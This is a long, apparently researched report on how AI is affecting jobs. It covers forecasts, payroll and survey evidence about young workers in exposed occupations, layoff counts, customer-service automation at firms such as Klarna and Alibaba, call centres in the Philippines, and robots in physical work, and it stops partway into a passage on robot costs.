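Employers were more optimistic about total employment in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. From their answers, the Forum estimates that 217 million jobs will appear and 128 million will disappear by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. AI accounts for about 19 million of the new jobs and 18 million of the lost ones.

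*One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that cashiers are expected to lose the most jobs, 11 million, while agricultural workers gain 12 million and construction workers 10 million. Moving from a declining role to a growing one would be hard, because 44 percent of the roles most similar to a declining role are declining too. The survey includes no role similar to cashier that employers expect to grow. Employers also expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training and not get it, up from 11 in the 2025 edition.

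The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecast 35 million more farmworkers by 2030, a figure that deserves particular caution. The report combined employers' expectations for each role with ILO counts of the people who do it. The employer survey left out small firms and informal work, according to the report's appendix, so the method applied large companies' plans to a workforce that includes many smallholders. It's also hard to believe that the outlook for the world's farms changed so much in the two years between editions.

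Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expect larger displacement, but not yet. In October 2026 Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). The estimate assumes AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. Briggs and Sarah Dong made the same assumption in August 2025 but estimated displacement of 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14 percent, so the result depends heavily on how they convert productivity gains into lost jobs.

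Briggs bases the timing on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterward. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. At that rate, a disrupted occupation of 100,000 people would lose an extra 12,000 jobs if a recession raised unemployment by three points.

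Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027. It expects the economy to grow 2.4 percent that year while companies hire and fire little, and it expects AI to displace more workers only after that, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). A downturn could bring those losses sooner. Dong has since described AI's effect on the labour market as increasingly visible, though Goldman's research in August found it in only a few industries, as Wilkins reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

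### How earlier forecasts fared

Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could take over 47 percent of jobs, but gave no firm date. Many people read this as a forecast of mass unemployment, but total US employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025. Their ranking of occupations by risk did somewhat better as a forecast. In the Chicago Fed's comparison, employment between 2019 and 2024 fell by an average of 2.6 percent in high-risk occupations and 6.3 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 1.9 percent in low-risk ones.

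Those averages depend heavily on a few outliers. Employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk job, rose by 130.6 percent. Employment in a low-risk category that combines surgical and physician assistants fell by 78.7 percent, which looks more like a change in how statisticians classify the job than a real loss of jobs. If the figures are simple averages, then without these two cases employment fell on average by 6.4 percent in the high-risk group and rose by 6.4 percent in the low-risk group. The scores may therefore have been of some use in predicting which jobs would shrink, but of little use in predicting by how much.

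Other forecasts had similar trouble. Anthropic's researchers cite a well-known measure that rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, but employment in most of those jobs kept growing over the next decade. They add that the Bureau's past projections usually got the direction right but predicted little more than a straight-line extension of earlier trends would have.

In 2023 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, with 69 million created and 83 million lost, according to The Business Standard's *Labour market 'churn' ahead with a quarter of jobs changing by 2027*. The next edition of its report forecast a net gain of 78 million by 2030. Both forecasts are hard to check because no agency counts the world's new and lost jobs by cause.

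Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but by November 2026 the four-week average of new claims for US unemployment benefits had fallen to its lowest on record.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. So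 far, better AI has not quickly led to large job losses, but the record is short.

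## What payroll records and surveys show

Unlike forecasts, payroll records show whom employers have already paid. Much of the American evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million workers.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou exposure score and tracked employment in each group after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

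Payroll records show no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment at the firms studied grew by about 6 percent from 2022 to June 2026, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19 percent. Roughly half of that shortfall is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that didn't happen.

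The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so its losses barely affect the total.

Firms shrank this group by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. So a typical case is a 23-year-old who doesn't get a first job at an insurer's call centre, while the agents already there keep theirs.

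The way people use AI also seems to matter. The researchers used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate automation from complementary use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of extra automation. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Occupations with more complementary use did not show this decline, although the pattern was less clear in later releases of the Claude data.

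Pay has moved much less than employment. But ADP's figures cover only base pay, so they would not show changes in the overtime, tips or commissions that many service workers depend on.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early evidence, not as an estimate of what AI caused. Earlier versions of their paper led with a decline of 13 percent, then 16 percent, from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm. Those estimates were sensitive to how the team processed the data, so the August 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison.

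More recent monthly figures look similar. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in July 2026 was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. A month earlier, Richardson put the changes at −0.2 and +0.6 percent. Employment of all workers aged 22 to 25 was still shrinking in July, by 1.3 percent.

### Which non-technical workers the data cover

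Manufacturing accounts for 23 percent of the ADP records, retail 6 percent, and leisure and hospitality 4 percent. Compared with the whole economy, the sample has too few people in shops, hotels and restaurants and too many in manufacturing and wholesale. It also has very few firms with fewer than ten employees. The main results leave out part-time workers, but adding part-time and temporary staff gave a similar pattern.

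A part-time cashier in a family shop is therefore missing for two reasons. The main sample also can't show displacement through shorter hours for part-time staff.

The exposure groups themselves are more informative about non-technical work. These are some of the common jobs in each:

| Exposure group in the ADP study | Common non-technical jobs |
|---|---|
| Least exposed | Maids, janitors, home health aides, warehouse labourers, forklift drivers, dishwashers |
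| Second | Cashiers, waiters, restaurant cooks, nursing assistants, crop workers, security guards |
| Third | Retail salespersons, lorry drivers, delivery drivers, taxi drivers |
| Fourth | Hotel desk clerks, shipping clerks, pharmacy technicians |
| Most exposed | Customer service representatives, receptionists, general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, telemarketers |

Most manual, caring and shop jobs are in the three groups where employment of young people grew, while clerical jobs are mostly in the two groups where it fell. Among home health aides, workers aged 22 to 25 have had larger gains than any other age group, according to the October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

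Clerks may also have less protection from experience than graduates do. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, so remote work or outsourcing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Declines were steeper for young women than for young men, because more of the women work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking.

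The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, but 13.2 points less in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration. Some of the disagreement may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates and advises against comparing totals across years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that young people may be finding exposed jobs at firms outside their sample. If so, the 19 percent figure reflects where young people work more than whether they work, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole country.

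### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In the ADP payroll data, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed fifth before ChatGPT was released. This relative employment had risen by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020, when office work continued from home while restaurants and shops were closed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had returned it to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 points came afterwards.

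Sceptics see the early part of this decline as evidence of causes other than AI. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs began deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. The US central bank also began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, and higher rates usually discourage hiring. Tucker found in a 2026 Census Bureau working paper that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4 percent in exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy.

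In a reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argued that interest rates do affect total employment but are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. The August study tests this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in one respect at a time:

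| Characteristic held equal | Growth gap for ages 22–25, most versus least exposed fifth (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 |

Of the three factors, only education makes a large difference, roughly halving the gap. With all three held equal, the remaining gap of 8 points is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Which figure better reflects AI's effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, the smaller figure is closer. If degrees mostly lead to textbook knowledge that AI reproduces well, holding education equal also removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

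Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the result with payroll records.

Sceptics can also cite *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which found that young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. But the United States has not had a recession this time. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. A weak hiring market probably explains part of the decline, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the rest, but nobody has yet measured the two shares convincingly.

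### Studies that find little change

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation. A better test of its effects would compare employers that use it with employers that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support staff.

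Chatbots were already common at work. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company version and trained people, 93 percent of workers had tried one and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. But payroll records up to December 2024 show no difference in earnings or hours between users and non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, and they are no different for daily users.

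Denmark had the same decline in young workers in exposed occupations as the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, although it has limits. A firm may stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to improve, before anyone there uses it much. A firm without chatbots may also lose customers to one that has them. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and the American gap has kept widening since.

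Some Danish workers did gain. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often into office support or IT support, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 points faster than those of other employed workers. But early users may be people who would have moved anyway, and too few workers moved to raise the average.

*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that 35 percent of workers in Norway used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, compared with 15 percent in the European Union. It describes research comparing people aged 22 to 25 in jobs more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT. Using Norwegian administrative records, Hernæs found that employment had grown by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations since October 2022 and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. For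 young workers, the estimated difference was zero but imprecise.

Most American firms that use AI also report no change in employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found the share to be about 95 percent. That figure counts firms rather than workers, so a large bank has the same weight as a bakery. A manager who has stopped filling vacancies may also answer "no change".

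### What a finding of no change can rule out

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, used the government's monthly household survey to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found no clear difference in employment. This could mean that AI has had no effect, or that the survey is too small to detect its effect. Statisticians call a study's ability to detect an effect of a given size its power.

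Suppose bank tellers spend a fifth of their time using AI, and each hour of use saves them 0.36 hours. AI then saves about 7 percent of their work, so a bank that used the whole saving to cut jobs would keep 93 of every 100 tellers. If a survey estimates the change in teller jobs with a margin of error of 8 percentage points, an estimate of zero is consistent with both no cuts and the full 7 percent cut.

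Meng and Chen applied this reasoning to the real surveys. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned all of that saving into job cuts, they would have cut roughly 2 to 3 million of the country's 155.5 million wage and salary jobs.

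The surveys can't rule out the possibility that employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. When Meng and Chen reran the Budget Lab's comparison, the data were consistent with a loss of up to about 0.39 hours of employment for each hour of AI use, slightly more than the 0.36 or so hours that workers save. In a second household-survey comparison, the loss could be as high as 0.45 hours, against 0.35 hours saved. Estimates from official data by occupation would need 51 to 64 percent less statistical uncertainty to rule out that possibility.

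The calculation also has weaknesses. It assumes that an hour of AI use has the same effect in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results. It is not evidence that millions of jobs have gone, because the same data are consistent with no losses at all. A finding of "no detectable effect" is much less reassuring when people use AI for 5 percent of their working time than it would be at 30 percent. As use grows, the same surveys should become better at detecting any effect.

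### Clerical, sales and manual jobs in official data

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey covers the shops and restaurants that ADP's sample misses. Meng and Chen used it to compare employment growth in 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025, the latest data. Growth was 2.7 percent lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure to AI, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

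Most of that difference disappears when the comparison stays within one broad group, such as clerks with other clerks. The shortfall then drops to 0.7 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Clerical work as a whole did worse than manual work, but the most exposed clerks did not clearly do worse than other clerks. The gap between groups may also be older than generative AI. The same comparison for 2016 to 2019 gives a shortfall of 1.6 percent, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

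Customer service stands out among clerical jobs, with nearly 5 percent fewer jobs in May 2025 than a year earlier. In sales, telemarketing has shrunk sharply, but cashiers and shop assistants have low or moderate exposure to language software, and online shopping and self-checkout are more obvious threats to them. In manual work, forklift jobs have grown while roofers' helpers have lost work, and chatbots are unlikely to explain either change.

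Because the occupational survey pools three years of responses, a sharp fall in clerical hiring during 2026 would take some time to show up fully.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work and counts the job cuts US employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report. That was 28 percent of the month's total and more than 16 times the number attributed to AI in October. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160 percent from the same months of 2025.

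Total announced cuts, by contrast, fell by 41 percent to 692,510 over the same eleven months. AI's share rose partly because other cuts shrank, above all in government, where they fell by 92 percent. Among industries that employ many non-technical workers, announced cuts fell by 77 percent in both retail and warehousing but rose by 172 percent in transportation and 133 percent in insurance.

These counts can overstate AI's effect because employers choose the reason they give. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Announced cuts are also only plans, and some cover many years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that consumer goods makers and insurers were prominent among the companies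 citing AI that month, and that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the counts, said they were tying AI to long-term plans. A few such announcements can multiply a monthly count before anyone has lost a job.

Even if the reported AI job cuts for 2026 are accurate, they amount to about one in 1,100 American wage and salary jobs. Blumenfeld also reports that employers' hiring plans for the year are up 36 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of layoffs having already begun.

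The counts can also understate the effect because they include only cuts that employers announce. The ADP study finds that jobs exposed to AI are shrinking mainly because firms hire fewer young people. A hotel group that stops replacing reservation clerks when they leave could halve the department in a few years without announcing any layoffs.

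## Customer service and office support: AI in use

AI's effects on office work are still unfolding, so payroll records and layoff counts show only part of them. An older wave of automation is complete in a job that was about as common among American women in 1920 as cashier or customer service work is among all American workers today.

### What happened to the telephone operators

Telephone operators once connected each call by hand at a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed mechanical switches in over half of it, so callers could dial for themselves. Because AT&T converted one city at a time, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. Their paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, uses census data on employment, and family-tree records to follow women whose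 surnames changed at marriage.

When a city automated its telephone switchboards, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were 8 percentage points less likely to be in the job than operators in cities that had kept their switchboards, where only about a quarter had stayed. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Women who were working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than they could otherwise have expected. A US government survey from the time found that 51 of 78 displaced operators had jobs a year later, 18 of them back with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

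Young women who reached working age after the conversion were as likely to have a job as young women before it. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties tended to get the secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as operator jobs, while teenagers more often waited on tables for lower pay.

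The estimates for these later groups are imprecise. They only just rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs, and they can't rule out a wage change of up to 10 percent in either direction. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that dialling did little for productivity, so cheaper calls don't explain the new jobs. Most of the secretarial growth came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new tasks for workers who had become available. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

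The telephone operators' case is relevant to call centres today. Operators changed jobs so often that the lost positions may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of some age groups, and American payroll data now also show a shortage of first jobs. But mechanical switches could only connect calls, so secretarial work remained a safe alternative, whereas today's language models can also do much of a secretary's work.

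### How a service system handles a request

Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, gets about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders, mostly about refunds, exchanges, repairs and late parcels. According to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), customers first reach a chatbot, which looks up the order and offers solutions from a fixed list. If none of these solves the problem, the customer can switch to a human agent in the same chat window. The agent sees the customer's past orders and can search a library of standard replies, often while handling several other chats.

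Newer systems can resolve a wider range of requests without a human agent. *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (Carey, 2026) lists booking changes, order tracking, password resets, receipts and basic policy questions. To change a booking, the software needs access to the booking system, and companies often run old systems that are hard to connect. Ashish Nagar, head of the customer service software company Level AI, considers connecting these systems a bigger obstacle than the quality of the AI. He also expects customers to resist software in health care, finance and insurance, where a mistake has worse consequences for them.

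Companies usually report the share of chats that software closes, which overstates the share of work it does. Suppose 100 customers write in, 90 with simple questions that take an agent 4 minutes each and 10 with disputes that take 20 minutes each. Software that closes the 90 simple chats saves 360 of the 560 minutes, or 64 percent. The saving is smaller still if an older chatbot was already answering some of those questions. Some chats also close because the customer gives up, with the problem unsolved.

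### Software that advises the agent

Early studies looked at software that suggests replies to a human agent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced such an assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less-skilled workers gained the most and the most experienced gained little. Fewer agents also quit. One likely reason for the productivity gains is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents to beginners. With a 14 percent gain, 88 agents could do the work of 100 if the number of issues stayed the same.

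Alibaba ran a randomised experiment that gave some Taobao agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Those with the assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings, and their customers typed less and sent fewer pictures. But their customers were just as likely as others to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant did not solve more problems.

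Agents whose ratings had been lowest before the experiment gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem, a decline that the average does not show. Ni and colleagues found that these top agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the tool, probably because it interrupted a routine that already worked.

Both studies suggest that AI assistance makes beginners more like experienced agents. Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay in that case. Neither study can show how many jobs would remain if software answered customers by itself, because a person handled every chat measured.

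### Companies that let software answer alone

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. According to Fortune (2024), it announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and had cut the average conversation from 11 minutes to two. The chatbot handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to the trade publication CX Dive.

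Klarna's figure of 700 agents is hard to interpret. It implies about 3,300 chats a month for each agent. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the chatbot was handling 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people, OODA Loop reports. That is about 1,600 requests per person, half the earlier rate. The chatbot clearly does a lot of work, but the number of jobs this equals depends on how the company counts.

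The people it replaced worked for outsourcing companies. Siemiatkowski says they moved to other clients and nobody lost a job, but as a former client of those companies, he isn't in a good position to know.

Klarna began hiring people again in May 2025, after admitting that its cost-cutting had hurt quality, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. The chatbot kept its two-thirds share, although headlines treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. The new agents are students, professionals and Klarna's own customers, who work remotely for extra money, which Siemiatkowski compares to driving for Uber. He now describes human service as a "VIP experience" and AI as the cheap version that everyone gets. Klarna plans to replace its outsourced agents with these recruits, so the new hiring could eliminate more full-time call-centre jobs.

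Uber cut 10 percent of the jobs in its customer service operation on 22 July 2026. The company said it wanted to simplify its operations and "embrace" AI, and this was the first time it had tied layoffs to AI, according to The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026). Uber doesn't publish the size of this operation, so the number of people affected is unknown. AI may explain only part of the cut. In the memo, the manager complained mostly about complexity and fragmented processes, and Uber also ordered remote staff to move near an office. Six weeks later, Uber announced a 10 percent cut across the whole company without mentioning AI, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026).

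Other large companies show a similar mixture of motives:

| Company | What happened to customer service staff | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Cut 4,000 roles by September 2025 | Chief executive said he needed fewer people |
| Microsoft | Support staff and contractors fell from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years | Automated more of its support over the same period |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Cut hundreds of contractors in Johannesburg, added over 140 jobs in Australia | Software closes almost nine in ten chats |
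| Hyatt | Cut 30 percent of its in-house support staff in the Americas in 2025 | Automates reservation changes, but says the cut was unrelated |
| H&M | Planned 181 layoffs at a Chicago call centre in February 2026 | Announcement did not mention AI |

The list is biased, since companies that changed nothing don't make news. A survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner gives a better sense of the scale of cuts. In it, 21 percent said their organisations had cut agents because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7 percent of the workforce (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). If the organisations were all the same size, that would be a loss of about 3.5 percent of agents overall. Nagar expects customer service employment to fall by 10 to 30 percent over five to ten years, which would require the rest of the industry to follow the companies in the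 table.

### Service quality and the pay of those who stay

Klarna reported that response times improved by 82 percent and repeat problems fell by 25 percent after the switch, yet its chief executive concluded that quality had suffered. Averages can improve while service gets worse for some customers, because they depend mostly on the many people with easy questions, who get an instant answer at any hour. A customer with a disputed payment may have to get past the chatbot to reach a person. Higher ratings also don't always come with fewer repeat contacts, as the Alibaba result shows. A company that tracks only ratings and speed could fail to notice that its service had become worse for the people who most need help.

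There is much less evidence on pay. The Danish study that found no effect on earnings included customer support staff, but they still answered customers themselves, so its result doesn't apply to teams that shrank because software resolves most chats. The expertise model predicts higher pay for agents left with only difficult cases. But if Klarna's arrangement spreads, they may compete with students and enthusiastic customers who want a few hours a week and don't depend on the income.

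### Call centres in the Philippines and India

If AI were displacing call-centre workers on a large scale, the Philippines should be one of the first places to lose jobs. The country's outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, IT support and back-office processing, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Contact centres account for most of those jobs, and their full-time workforce grew by 4 percent to 1.68 million, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The contact-centre figures come from the industry's trade association, which has an interest in reporting good news.

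Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also points to unemployment, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9 percent to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). National unemployment is a weak test of call-centre job losses. The 2021 rates were still high because of the pandemic, and the Philippine labour force is about 50 million, so losing 100,000 call-centre jobs would raise the rate by only 0.2 points. India's national rate is even less informative about its call centres.

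*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre headcount in October 2026 at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters tracked since 2009, only the latest eight had lower headcount than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing.

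**Growing demand.** Slok attributes the Philippine growth to AI making each call cheaper, which leads companies to buy more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. It requires demand to grow by a larger proportion than the price falls (a price elasticity above 1). That seems unlikely for calls about lost passwords, though cheaper service could lead companies to offer help in more languages or at more hours. A stronger objection is that call-centre employment is falling worldwide, when it should be rising if cheaper calls were creating more work for people than AI removes.

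**Work moved from rich countries.** A Filipino agent earns between $243 and $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States, according to Rogelberg, so companies have a strong reason to move calls there. AI may help them do it. Automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, according to earlier work by Brynjolfsson that Rogelberg cites, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is now making it easier to trade labour across languages in the same way. A decline that started in rich countries fits this explanation.

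Offshoring seems to explain only part of the fall in American customer service jobs. Philippine contact centres grew by 4 percent, or roughly 65,000 jobs, while the United States lost about 130,000 customer service jobs in the year to May 2025. Even if every new Philippine job had come from an American call centre, half of the American loss would remain. The Commonwealth Bank also did the opposite of offshoring, cutting agents in South Africa while it hired in Australia.

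The third possibility is that the full effect has not arrived yet. In a survey reported in Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, just over half of Philippine contact-centre firms described themselves as at a moderate stage of AI adoption. Recent industry news also fits a delay. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows. In July 2026 the national outsourcing association lowered its forecasts of revenue and employment for 2028 (菲律宾商报, *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*, 2026). By September its strategy had shifted from adding staff to building AI skills and more complex services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

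Lag and offshoring together fit the evidence better than growing demand does. Companies can first move calls to a cheaper country and later automate them there, in which case Philippine growth in 2025 would be a poor guide to 2030. If Philippine contact-centre employment keeps growing once most firms have moved past the moderate stage, that would suggest demand is growing after all. New applicants are most at risk, because current agents can learn to handle harder cases, while school leavers need to be hired for the easy ones.

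### Secretaries, data-entry clerks and receptionists

Researchers have studied office support far less than call centres, and no experiment like Alibaba's shows what happens to secretaries when software takes over part of their work. Findings about service systems are still useful here, because much of the work overlaps.

Data-entry clerks are in the weakest position because their job is mostly reading forms, typing them in and checking the entries. When software does all three, clerks have no other work to fill the time saved, except the forms the software can't read.

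A receptionist's job splits more clearly into tasks that software can do and tasks that need a person. The systems that change bookings for Hyatt can also take calls for a dental practice, but someone still has to greet patients, find a missing file and calm a frightened child. How many receptionists keep their jobs depends on the size of the employer. If software takes half the work, a practice with one receptionist will probably keep her, because someone has to be at the front desk all day, while a hospital with ten can cut five.

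Secretaries do the most varied work of the three, and their tasks depend on one another. Arranging a meeting well, for example, requires knowing whom the manager wants to avoid. The more likely outcome is that one secretary supports five managers instead of three, and the employer doesn't replace a colleague who retires.

Revelio Labs finds that half of the people who leave call centres in middle-income countries for other work move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Another 10.8 percent move to technical support, software or similar roles, where the typical pay rise is 7 to 13 percent. According to an ILO working paper that Revelio Labs cites, the office jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but they have been a common way for women and young people to get their first secure job.

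## Driving, warehouses, shops and care: machines in physical work

Software that answers calls needs only access to a company's computers, but a machine that cleans rooms or carries passengers also has to work in the physical world. The machine must save enough in wages to cover its price, and those wages are often low.

A hotel cleaner may find a wet towel under one bed and a broken glass in the next room. Each object needs a different grip, and a robot that gets the grip wrong can hurt someone. Rare events are harder still for robots to handle. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But in November the state barred its cars from freeways because they had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California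 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can affect the whole fleet, whereas a regulator can suspend one bad human driver without stopping the others.

A driverless taxi replaces the driver on each trip. A floor-cleaning robot may do only part of a cleaner's work, leaving the cleaner with fewer paid hours. In other jobs, people keep their hours while software sets their pace and records what they do. Employment counts include the lost jobs but not the reduced hours or the changes in pace and monitoring.

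### When a robot pays for itself

An employer saves money if the pay a robot replaces in a year is more than the robot's yearly cost:

yearly cost = price ÷ years of life + upkeep + supervision

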